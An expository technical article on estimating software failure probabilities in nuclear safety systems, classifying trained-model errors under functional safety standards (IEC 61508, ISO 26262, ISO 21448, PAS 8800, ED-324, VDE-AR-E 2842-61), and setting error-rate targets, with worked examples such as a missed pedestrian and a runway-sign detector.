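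When there are no failures to count, the choice of starting belief, or prior, can alone change the estimate by a factor of two. An NRC handbook recommends using the Jeffreys prior instead, which puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. With that prior, the average falls to 0.5/10,001, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### The failure that nobody could repeat

In the first run, one test produced no trip signal. The team repeated that test about 100 times, and the system tripped every time. The second run had no such failure either, so the team concluded that the test equipment had caused the missing signal.

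That may well be right, but the evidence is not strong, because a Heisenbug would look much the same. The loop system and the test computer were not synchronized, so the timing differed from one attempt to the next. If a race condition stopped the trip once in 1,000 attempts at that case, 100 repeats would all succeed about 90% of the time. Counting the event as a software failure, and using only the first run, gives an estimate of 2/10,002, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is still inside the range the team reported, but the claim changes from "no failures" to "one failure that nobody understands", which a regulator might reasonably treat very differently.

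The profile is correct for estimating an average failure probability over all demands, but it includes few tests of rare accidents. Three cutsets (a pump failure, a valve failure and a plugged flow sensor) made up 86% of the demands, and the team put all three in the same category of effects on the loop. A flow-control valve closing by itself made up only 0.07%, or about seven of the 10,000 tests. With the team's own prior, seven successes give an average failure probability of 1/9 for that accident. A PRA analyst who needs a separate probability for each accident would have to run far more tests of the rare ones.

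The simulation left out the secondary cooling side, so the team imitated failures there by changing how well heat transferred to it. It also gave redundant sensors the same value, although real sensors differ slightly from one another.

Chu and colleagues say that the tests cover hardware, software and the communication between them, because the tests treat the system as a black box. According to the minutes of the 2014 meeting, the tests do not cover hardware or the operating system. The minutes are more convincing on random hardware failures, since tests on one working unit will hardly ever catch a component that breaks once in decades. But the operating system was running during every test, so the tests do cover it, though only for the kinds of use they included.

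The PRA also showed that the exact software failure probability matters little for this system, because a separate plant protection system always backs it up. Even a much larger probability would barely raise the frequency of core damage. In such a case an analyst could settle for fewer tests. It seems a good general rule to check first how much the result depends on the software failure probability.

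### Treating software like the rest of the equipment

EPRI's approach is simpler. It has nine steps, and its central idea is to model digital components like analog ones after allowing for the differences. The main difference in redundant systems is that software raises the share of failures that affect every channel at once. The advisers liked the rule that analysts should work with the system's designers, but Stetkar pointed out that the report did not address uncertainty in the numbers.

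Bob Enzinna of AREVA, a reactor manufacturer, argued at the same meeting that digital systems contribute little to the failure probability of a component such as a valve, and that overly cautious assumptions about common causes can lead to counterproductive decisions. He wanted analysts to give credit for design features that stop a failure from spreading between channels. He had a stake in the question, because AREVA sold such systems and EPRI had based key parts of its method on his work. But he has a point about excessive caution. In the invented example, an analyst who sets the software value at 10⁻³ out of caution makes every hardware improvement look worthless.

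Between 2010 and 2014, Nordic researchers built a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a fictional plant to try out ways of modelling digital systems. They also worked on how to define and quantify software failure modes. Researchers have proposed keeping the model simple and using operating history to quantify the failures.

### What operating experience can supply

Operating records show that software failures happen in nuclear plants. In *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues collected such events from commercial plants and several other industries, and used them to decide how to model software in a probabilistic risk assessment.

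Getting a probability from the records is much harder. Suppose 100 reactors use the same protection software and each has one real demand a year. Ten years without a failure would give 1,000 demands, enough to show only that the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻³, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁴ would take about 300 years without a failure. Plants also differ in their software versions, settings and demands.

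Members of the advisory committee complained that common-cause failures are rare and that companies keep their data on them private. Liu, Ma and Lane, in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, still list limited experience as a reason the risk is difficult to quantify. They add that people classify failure modes inconsistently and that ordinary PRA models represent the dependence between hardware and software poorly. Only the first problem will shrink as plants accumulate years of use.

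### How far analysts agree

One way to test the methods is to have several teams model the same plant. In 2017 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency approved a benchmark called DIGMAP, based on the digital systems of a fictitious boiling water reactor. The agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) compares six organizations' models of this reactor. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) Because all six modelled the same plant, the comparison can separate differences in method from differences between real plants.

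Such a benchmark can reveal that one team left out a common-cause group or used too coarse a model, but not whether the probabilities are right, because there is no real reactor whose failures could be counted. If six teams all assumed a software failure probability of 10⁻⁴, their results could agree closely and all be wrong by a factor of ten.

A follow-up called DIGMORE adds more systems, including a second, different protection system and a hardwired backup. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2025) still listed the DIGMORE report as upcoming. *Probabilistic risk assessment of a digital I&C architecture*, from the Finnish research institute VTT, keeps only common-cause and other high-level failures in the PRA itself and does the complicated arithmetic separately, because the common-cause calculations were so difficult. That makes the model easier to read, but a reviewer also has to check the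 separate calculation.

Analysts broadly agree that software belongs in the risk model and that common-cause failure is the main concern, but they have not agreed on how to estimate the probability of failure.

### Limits on what anyone may claim

Regulators can deal with this by refusing to accept very small failure probabilities. For example, the British guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 ruled out any claim below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. Like the lower end of the SIL 4 band, such a limit restricts only what anyone may claim, and a program may be more reliable than that.

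In the invented example, the limit fixes the total at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year however carefully the developers work. The owner can lower it only by adding a different kind of protection. A simple hardwired backup that fails on one demand in 1,000, independently of the main system, reduces the frequency to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The limit therefore gives designers a reason to add diversity, which is probably its most useful effect. Its drawback is that an excellent program and a decent one get the same value, so the PRA gives the owner no reason to pay for the better one.

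The NRC has relied mainly on design rules. Its staff told the 2014 meeting that a reliability calculation can be informative but can't by itself support a finding of "reasonable assurance" of safety. One adviser, Charles Brown, listed the principles he thought should come first, including redundancy, independence, limited access and simplicity, and the staff agreed that probabilities could not replace them.

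Since 1993 the commission's policy on common-cause failure has required applicants to assess whether such a failure could disable a digital protection system, and to provide a different means of performing any safety function it could disable. In 2023 the commissioners widened the policy to let applicants use risk assessments to justify other solutions, in some cases without a diverse automatic backup. This makes the software failure probability more important in licensing. An owner who wants to leave out the backup has to show that the remaining risk is small, and in the invented example that risk is less than a fifth as large with a software probability of 10⁻⁵ as with 10⁻⁴. The Idaho tests could not support the lower value, because their upper limit was 3 × 10⁻⁴.

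## Deciding which kind of failure a trained model's error is

Unlike the program in the vessel's logic unit, whose behavior somebody wrote, a trained model is a function whose behavior comes from fitting it to data. To make a pedestrian detector for a car, for example, developers collect images and mark the people in them. A training program then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs mostly match the marks. The detector then processes new images from the car's camera, and the car brakes if it detects a person ahead.

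Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses a woman in a dark coat who steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, and the car hits her. The camera, the processor and the brakes all worked. An engineer has to decide whether this was a random hardware failure or a systematic failure under IEC 61508.

### The definitions applied to one missed pedestrian

| Part of the definition | Does the miss fit? |
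|---|---|
| Random: occurs at a random time | Yes, nobody knows when such a scene will come up |
| Random: results from degradation of hardware | No, nothing degraded |
| Systematic: has a deterministic link to a certain cause | Partly, because the same image gives the same miss but the cause is hard to identify |
| Systematic: only a modification eliminates it | Partly, because retraining can remove this miss but may add others |
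| Systematic: maintenance without modification does not cure it | Yes, a new computer with the same model would miss her too |
| Systematic: simulating the cause reproduces it | Yes, by replaying the image |

Because no hardware degraded, the miss can't be a random hardware failure. IEC 61508 has only two classes of failure, so it must be systematic. But that conclusion comes from elimination, and two parts of the definition of systematic failure fit the miss badly.

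The "certain cause" of a trained model's error is hard to identify. The mistyped pressure limit was a single wrong number that anyone could find by checking the specification, but no single weight in the detector is wrong in that sense. Hunter (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, suggests that the cause is the learning process, the environment and the data. That is probably right, but it describes the whole project more than a particular fault. Hunter thinks it is too early to dismiss such failures as just systematic. He adds that the answer also depends on whether learning stops before release, since a model that keeps learning in use can acquire new faults.

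The detector also has no full specification to violate. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves most of the requirement undefined. Somebody has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden one can be before the detector is allowed to miss it, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. Even then, nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, which is largely why people train a model.

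And the developers expected some misses from the start. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple example in which a classifier has to sort objects into two groups using one measurement, and the groups overlap. Suppose the detector reduced each image to a score, which averages 4 for pedestrians and 0 for background, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases:

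| Report a pedestrian if the score is above | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold would have saved a woman who scored 1.5, but the car would then brake needlessly far more often. No threshold removes both kinds of error. A better score might separate the groups further, so the errors aren't inevitable in general. But unlike someone who mistypes a pressure limit, a developer who releases the detector with a threshold of 2 has accepted that it will miss some people.

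### What retraining fixes and what it breaks

The obvious remedy is to add images like the one at dusk to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining can change every weight, so it can change the answer for any image, whereas a programmer who corrects the pressure limit from 12 bar to 10 changes the output only for pressures between 10 and 12.

A negative flip occurs when the old version of a model got an input right and the new version gets it wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs on which this happens.

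In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), Ricci, Biondi and colleagues measured how often updating an image classifier makes it misclassify images it had classified correctly. They trained a small network on half the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, then a larger network on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. Yet 6.14% of the test images went from right to wrong, so 9.37% must have gone from wrong to right.

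They could reduce the negative flips but not eliminate them. Their most effective method trained the new network partly to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. This cut the negative flips to 3.49% while still correcting the old network's errors on about 9.2% of the images.

Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers five updates of openly available models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the old versions solved 43 to 125 tasks, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every update. In one task, n cars drive each way along a road and the program has to return the number of collisions. The old model correctly answered n², but the new one answered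 n(n − 1)/2.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found in *MUSCLE* that language-model updates with smaller gains had more negative flips, cases where the new model does worse than the old one. The highest rates exceeded 60%, but rates from different tasks are hard to compare because even a slight drop in a summary's score can count as a flip when a model writes summaries.

These percentages may not carry over to pedestrian detectors, and most of the updates changed far more than a few training images. The closest case is in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), where developers retrain the same starting model on the old data plus some new data. This also led to a high negative flip rate.

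Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence in an answer could warn engineers that an update would break it. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen answer that the update broke had a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 50%. The result was 74% to 84% on one multiple-choice test, but only 44% to 64% on HumanEval. The new model's confidence did better on the programming tasks, though no signal worked best for every task and update.

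The clause about modification therefore holds for the miss at dusk but not for misses in general. An engineer can run the new detector on the same image and confirm that it now detects the woman. This doesn't show that the new detector misses fewer people, or that it still detects everyone the old one did, so each retrained detector has to be tested again across the whole range of use.

### Four views of the same error

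In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a trained model's errors are systematic. She objects to applying hardware methods to trained models, such as listing how each component can fail and how often. Those methods assume random breakdowns, and she thinks they distract from the design problems that cause the harm. Derek Jones had briefly made the same case on the mailing list in 2019, writing that learned models "are essentially programs". The Institution of Engineering and Technology's guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, likewise has a section on avoiding systematic errors due to data.

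This view correctly implies that swapping the car's computer won't help. But the standards control systematic faults mainly through specification, review and testing against requirements, and a detector has no complete specification to review. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. The usual remedies for systematic faults therefore don't fit the detector's errors well. Khlaaf also uses probabilities in her sample risk assessment, where she gives biased output from a language model a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹.

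Other engineers accept that the model is deterministic and still give it a failure probability. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) calls a fixed model's right and wrong responses "systematic", then derives a probability of failure from how often each input occurs, as others have done for ordinary software. This probability is compatible with Khlaaf's classification, which implies that somebody has to change the model. The probability estimates how often the model will fail until then.

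Braband and Schäbe go further and treat the model's errors as random failures, which use up part of the allowance for dangerous hardware failures. If a function may fail dangerously 10⁻⁷ times per hour and the hardware accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁸, the model may contribute at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. One of their reasons is that the training data are a sample, so the weights fitted to them vary randomly. Training does vary in this way, because different images would have produced a different detector. But the manufacturer installs the same detector in every car, and the average failure rate of all the detectors that training might have produced is weak evidence of that detector's failure rate.

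A more serious problem is that the probability depends on how often each kind of scene occurs, and Burton says nobody can fully characterise this for a system as complex as automated driving. Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial. The aviation industry has had the same argument. Pai (2023) reported in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that the committee writing guidance for trained models in aircraft was split on whether such models have failure rates. EASA, the European regulator, accepted failure rates for trained models but not for software, which Pai thought was contradictory.

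Burton proposes to attribute a trained model's errors to insufficiencies, a term from a separate car standard, ISO 21448, rather than treat them as hardware faults or ordinary software faults. An insufficiency, such as poor detection of dark clothing, results from limits in the training data or the model's structure. A triggering condition, such as dusk, exposes the insufficiency and produces a wrong output. The wrong output becomes a safety failure if nothing later in the system catches it. Under his proposal, the existing standards still apply when a software bug or a broken chip makes the model run incorrectly.

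An insufficiency looks a lot like an ordinary fault that has no effect until something triggers it, and IEC 61508 already counts mistakes in a specification as systematic. The main difference is that an insufficiency can exist even if nobody made a mistake. The detector can have excellent training data, pass every test its developers set and still miss the woman.

A stronger argument for a separate category is that the probabilities of a model's errors may be unknown. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), also from Burton's institute at Fraunhofer, borrows a distinction between decisions where the probabilities are known and decisions where they are not. An engineer with 20 recorded valve failures knows the probabilities, but an engineer with a new detector may not, because nobody knows all the kinds of scene the car will meet. According to the paper,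 people also struggle to specify the task because a pedestrian is not a property of any pixel, so the concept exists at a different level from the data the model receives.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, also describe a new class of failure, "reasoning failures". They say a difference between the training data and the data in use often triggers these failures. But the shutdown program also failed more often when the company moved it from plant A to plant B, so such a difference can't be what makes the class new.

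Assessors can also start from the hazard and classify the failure later. Khlaaf wants them to ask what harm the whole system can do under the conditions it is meant for. In her example, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An assessor can check this without deciding what kind of failure would cause a violation.

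A fatal crash in March 2018 supports this approach. An experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her over the last five seconds. Uber had also disabled Volvo's braking system, and its own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A system that slowed down for any obstacle it couldn't identify might have avoided the collision, whichever kind of failure the unstable classification was.

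Still, the label affects which defence to choose. If the detector's misses were like random breakdowns, a second camera and computer running the same model would catch most of them. Because the misses are repeatable, two copies that see nearly the same image will probably both miss the woman. A radar would be more useful because it works differently.

### How a detector differs from ordinary software

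An engineer could draw the shutdown program's failure regions on a map with two or three axes. A colour image with a million pixels has three million values, so an engineer can't map an image detector's failure regions this way. Programmers can test ordinary software just above and below each limit in its specification, but a detector has no written limits to test around.

Failures also cluster. Braband and Schäbe note that if a model puts one point on the wrong side of the boundary, it will get nearby points wrong too. So a single error in the training data can correspond to many errors in use. For a car, nearby points include the next few camera frames, and one miss will often be the first of several. Burton therefore suggests that safety requirements might limit the number of successive errors as well as the average error rate.

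A detector's inputs also change after release. People start riding electric scooters or buy a new style of coat, and the failure probability changes although the model hasn't. This happens to ordinary software too, but the owner of plant B can look up how often it freezes there. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use a monitor that compares incoming images with the training images. It runs a statistical test on each of the three colour channels and flags the image if any test gives a p-value of 0.01 or less. The vehicle then switches to a more cautious mode. With three tests at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag up to 3% of ordinary images. It could also miss the case at dusk, because a half-hidden person need not make the image statistically unusual. They tested the method only on traffic-sign recognition in a simulated convoy.

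Copying the model across a fleet makes these problems worse. Suppose 100,000 cars run the same detector, and each has on average a one-in-a-million chance per day of a dangerous miss. The fleet should then have about 37 misses a year. If they were random breakdowns, they would come about ten days apart on average. If they happen only in heavy snow, and it snows heavily on one day a year, all 37 would happen on that day. The annual average is the same, but the manufacturer would have no warning on the other 364 days. Braband and Schäbe require all copies to work in similar environments, which makes the average more meaningful but doesn't prevent such a cluster.

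Ordinary software has the same weakness, as the leap-year fault showed. The manufacturer can learn from one car's failure and update the whole fleet, but an update to a trained model also brings its negative flips to every car.

### Language models

In the examples so far, the same input has always given the same output. A language model, the kind of trained model behind chatbots, often gives different answers to the same question. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked.

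Suppose a plant uses a language model to read technicians' notes and report whether they reopened the isolating valve after a test. For each note x, there is now a probability q(x) that the answer is wrong, and the overall probability of failure is

pfd = Σ p(x) q(x), summed over all notes.

For the shutdown program, q(x) was always 0 or 1. Here it can be anything in between, so two identical copies can read the same note and only one of them gets it wrong. Nothing has degraded, so by elimination IEC 61508 would still call the error systematic. As with the bit flip, the label hardly describes what happens. (The software draws its "random" numbers from a formula, so somebody who records the starting value can in principle repeat the draw. The starting value is then one more input.)

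Asking the model again can help with only some notes. If the model gets a note wrong 2% of the time and the plant takes the majority of three independent answers, the error rate falls to about 0.12%. If an ambiguous note misleads the model 90% of the time, the same vote is wrong 97% of the time. An average error rate over all notes would hide this difference.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Sheng and Lu used this setting and treated the answers as reproducible. In principle they are, but computers store numbers with limited digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up a very large number of terms.

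The order can change because a server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and may divide up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. Usually this makes no visible difference. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token depends on the one chosen. The same question can then get a different answer because other people were using the server. Like the clock interrupt in the race condition, the batch is an input that the user can't see or control. In the mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2019) doubted for a similar reason that trained models are deterministic in any useful sense. He thought nobody could determine the effect of rounding errors across trillions of calculations, though he gave no measurements.

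Such variation also complicates the measurement of negative flips. If a model gets each of 100 tasks wrong 5% of the time, at random, about 5% of the tasks it solves on one run will "flip" on the next without any update. Sheng and Lu took a single answer from each version, and they cite Jon-Paul Cacioli, who argues that repeated answers give a more reliable measure. They ran the models on their own hardware at zero temperature, so chance probably explains few of their flips. A plant that rents a model on a shared server should first compare two runs of the old version to measure how much its answers vary without an update.

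## What safety standards require of trained models

A company that sells a trained model for a safety function has to satisfy an assessor, however its engineers classify the model's errors. The documents that apply depend on the sector, and several of those written for AI are still drafts.

| Sector | Document | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Current |
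| General industry | IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed on 13 November 2026, publication pending |
| General industry | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, for information only |
| General industry | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development |
| Cars | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Current |
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 |
| Aviation | ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
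| Germany, several sectors | VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Complete since September 2023 |

### Three classes of AI technology

The starting point for general industry is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, which works with the IEC on computing standards.) The report sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it:

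- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing standards such as IEC 61508.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that give the technology the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify a sufficient set of other methods.

Suppose the maker of the vessel's pressure sensor fits a straight line to calibration data to correct the readings for temperature. The line is strictly a trained model, but it would probably be class I, because it has only two fitted numbers and an engineer can compare them with the known physics of the sensor. The pedestrian detector belongs in class II at best, because no known physical law connects the pixels of an image with the presence of a pedestrian. If its developers can't find adequate ways to check it, it is class III, so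 a model can move from class III to class II when somebody invents a better method.

For models that existing standards do not fully cover, ISO/IEC divides the work into three stages. The developer chooses the properties that matter at each stage and derives acceptance criteria from them. For the pedestrian detector, this might look as follows:

1. **Collecting data:** the images include enough people in dark clothing at dusk.
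2. **Learning from the data:** a slight change in brightness does not make the trained model lose a pedestrian.
3. **Producing outputs:** the car's computer processes each image in time to brake.

A separate scale, the usage level, describes how much the AI affects the final system. A model can affect safety even if it is outside the safety function. Suppose a trained controller regulates the vessel's pressure and the conventional shutdown stays in place. If the controller lets the pressure exceed the limit once a year instead of once in ten years, the shutdown must fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, instead of once in 200, which raises its required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

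TR 5469 does not add a third kind of failure to random hardware failures and systematic failures. It repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure but extends the list of measures against such failures, because developers of trained models work more from data than from a specification.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The February 2025 draft of Part 1 uses the three classes to define its scope. According to IEC, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, according to a note.

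A class III detector could therefore run on a processor with a calculated failure rate and a SIL, although Part 1 provides no way to assess the detector itself. Readers of an AI computer's data sheet should check whether a "SIL 3" rating covers more than the hardware.

The draft of Part 3, on software, has a different scope. It lists class III beside class II and mentions TS 22440 only in a note, as a source of further details. This may be a drafting error, since the foreword in IEC (2025) limits all AI requirements to references to external guidance. The cross-references don't match either. According to Part 1, clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 define the classes, but clause 3.2.17 in the draft of Part 4 is about checking the output of software tools.

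In mid-November 2026, after the vote had closed, IEC still listed Part 1 as in development. The final text's list of changes includes the clarification about AI but does not repeat the wording on classes I and II, which may have changed since the draft. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

TS 22440 matters more for a class II model and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements to use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 3, which has the same title as the 2024 report (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, developers of class II models will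 have to wait for the requirements it refers to.

The draft of IEC 61508 does not require an error rate for a model, and it still treats the probability of systematic failures as generally unquantifiable. But it allows a company that has met all the requirements to claim that a safety function achieves its target failure measure. IEC bases the requirements on industrial experience and judgement, and industry has decades of experience with conventional safety software but much less with trained models. The claim will therefore be harder to defend for a class II model.

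Until the new documents appear, engineers have little guidance to follow. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The engineering body IET says that a company in Britain can argue from first principles where no standard or recognised code exists, and should take a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe. The simplest precaution is to keep the model out of the safety function, as with the vessel's trained controller, and use a conventional shutdown to protect people from its errors.

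### Cars

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, both random and systematic. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance. Burton attributes a trained model's errors to these insufficiencies, but they also occur in conventional equipment. For example, a radar that can't distinguish a metal plate on the road from a stopped car may work as its designers intended and still make its own vehicle brake dangerously on a motorway.

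ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered PAS 8800, divides the risks from AI between these two standards. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. For the woman whom the detector missed at dusk, the division would probably be:

| Why the detector missed her | Kind of problem | Standard to start from |
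|---|---|---|
| Radiation changed a weight in memory | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| A programming mistake turned the camera image upside down | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 |
| The training data had too few dark coats | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| The requirements left out half-hidden people | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |

Some cases fit both standards. If a faulty script deletes the dusk images before training, the cause is an ordinary programming mistake, but the result is a model that performs poorly at dusk. PAS 8800 covers both the dataset and the tools for building the model, so the developer has to deal with the script however the fault is classified.

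ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings through sensors and processing algorithms. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance, which is covered by PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

PAS 8800 has no counterpart to IEC 61508's tables of techniques. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Instead, each project needs an assurance argument, a structured case that links the claim of safety to the evidence for it. For the pedestrian detector, the work would go roughly like this:

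1. The team derives the model's safety requirements from those of the car, such as the distance at which it must detect a person.
2. It specifies, builds and checks the datasets as carefully as other parts of the design.
3. It tests the model by itself and then as part of the larger system.
4. It analyses the errors, looks for their causes and chooses measures to reduce the risk.
5. After release, it collects data from the road. If a new kind of miss turns up, the team retrains the model, then validates and approves it again before updating the cars.

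Renewed validation is particularly important because retraining can introduce negative flips.

Under PAS 8800, quantitative targets and qualitative arguments both have a role in the safety case, but there is no single error rate that every model must meet. This is reasonable for a document that covers everything from engine control to automated driving. The drawback is that two companies could present equally complete arguments for detectors with quite different error rates, so acceptance depends heavily on the assessor's judgment.

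ISO 26262 alone is enough for some AI technology, and ISO equates this case with class I of TR 5469. PAS 8800 doesn't otherwise use TR 5469's three classes explicitly, so a supplier can't satisfy a carmaker just by stating that its detector is class II.

### Aviation

Aircraft makers want trained models for tasks that are hard to program conventionally. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths. A joint committee of the engineering society SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, began work on AI in 2019. Its main document has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324.

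In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. EUROCAE has since moved the target date to 31 December 2026.

According to Pai, the first issue covers only supervised, offline learning, in which people supply the correct answers for training and the model stops learning before release. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic" qualities, which is an odd description of a detector that no longer learns.

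EASA groups one or more models into a "machine learning constituent". Pai considers this equivalent to an item, the unit of hardware or software in existing aviation guidance. Hardware items have failure rates and software items don't, so this equivalence doesn't settle whether an aircraft maker may allocate a probability target to a model.

If trained models can have failure rates, the model's rate and the hardware's rate must together stay within the target, as in Braband and Schäbe's proposal, and the manufacturer must support the model's rate with evidence. Otherwise, the safety calculation covers only the hardware, and the manufacturer relies on rigorous development to limit the model's errors.

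EASA accepted failure rates for models in a proposed concept paper from 2023. That paper is a weak basis for a certification plan in late 2026, so a manufacturer should agree with the regulator on how to treat model errors before it divides up the probability target. It would be risky to assume that a failure rate can replace development rigor, since a hardware item may need both.

### Germany

VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is an application rule for autonomous and cognitive systems from the German electrical engineering association VDE. Its six parts cover terms, management, three stages of development, and the period after release. VDE (2023) announced that the rule was complete and described IEC 61508 as an essential starting point for it. An English version of Part 5, VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), came out in July 2025.

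The rule is broader than a functional safety standard because it also covers security, usability and ethical issues. At component level, it supplements the usual work on hardware and software with "AI blueprints", which describe how to apply a particular AI method.

According to some accounts, the rule includes "uncertainty-related failures" as a third class, alongside random and systematic failures. VDE's announcements don't mention this class, so these accounts remain unconfirmed.

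Ralph Welge, co-chair of the working group, acknowledged gaps in verification methods in 2023 and called for research. The gaps are serious because a developer could follow the whole lifecycle and still not know how to show that the finished model is good enough.

### The rules compared

| Document | How it classifies a model's error | Does it want a number for the model? | Rigor |
|---|---|---|---|
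| Draft IEC 61508 with TS 22440 | Systematic, since nothing has degraded | IEC 61508 does not require one | IEC 61508 methods for class I, plus TS 22440 for class II |
| PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Malfunction or functional insufficiency | Quantitative targets have a role, but there is no universal rate | Project-specific assurance argument, control of datasets, monitoring in use |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Committee divided in 2023 | Committee divided in 2023 | Process assurance for supervised, offline learning |
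| EASA's 2023 concept paper | As a failure that can have modes and a rate | Accepts failure rates | Objectives with suggested ways to meet them |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Third class reported but unconfirmed | No figure in VDE's announcements | Full lifecycle, including market monitoring |

These differences affect a supplier who sells the same person detector to a carmaker and to a factory that uses it to stop robots near workers. The supplier would record a missed person in a dark coat as a functional insufficiency for the carmaker and as a systematic failure for the factory. It could give both customers much of the same evidence about training data and testing, though their operating conditions differ. Neither PAS 8800 nor the draft of IEC 61508 sets an acceptable miss rate, so the supplier would have to justify one for each use.

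## Setting and checking an error-rate target for a trained model

If an assessor accepts an error rate for a trained model, the developer still has to choose the rate and show that the model meets it. Pai works through the example of an aviation model that detects runway signs.

### From a missed alert to a missed image

The model is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead, the model checks each image for "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew if they are heading into a restricted area. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. Pilots should see the signs anyway, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai sets a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per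 taxi operation.

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the model has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, which takes 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection, in which the model processes 12 images. Pai then derives the requirements as follows:

1. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of the 12 images. It therefore misses the sign if the model fails on seven or more.
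2. If the model misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
3. This equals the target when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.
4. The measured miss rate will differ somewhat from the true one. Pai allows a tolerance ε of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a probability δ of 0.001 that the difference is larger. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on such differences, then requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = 26,393 independent test images.

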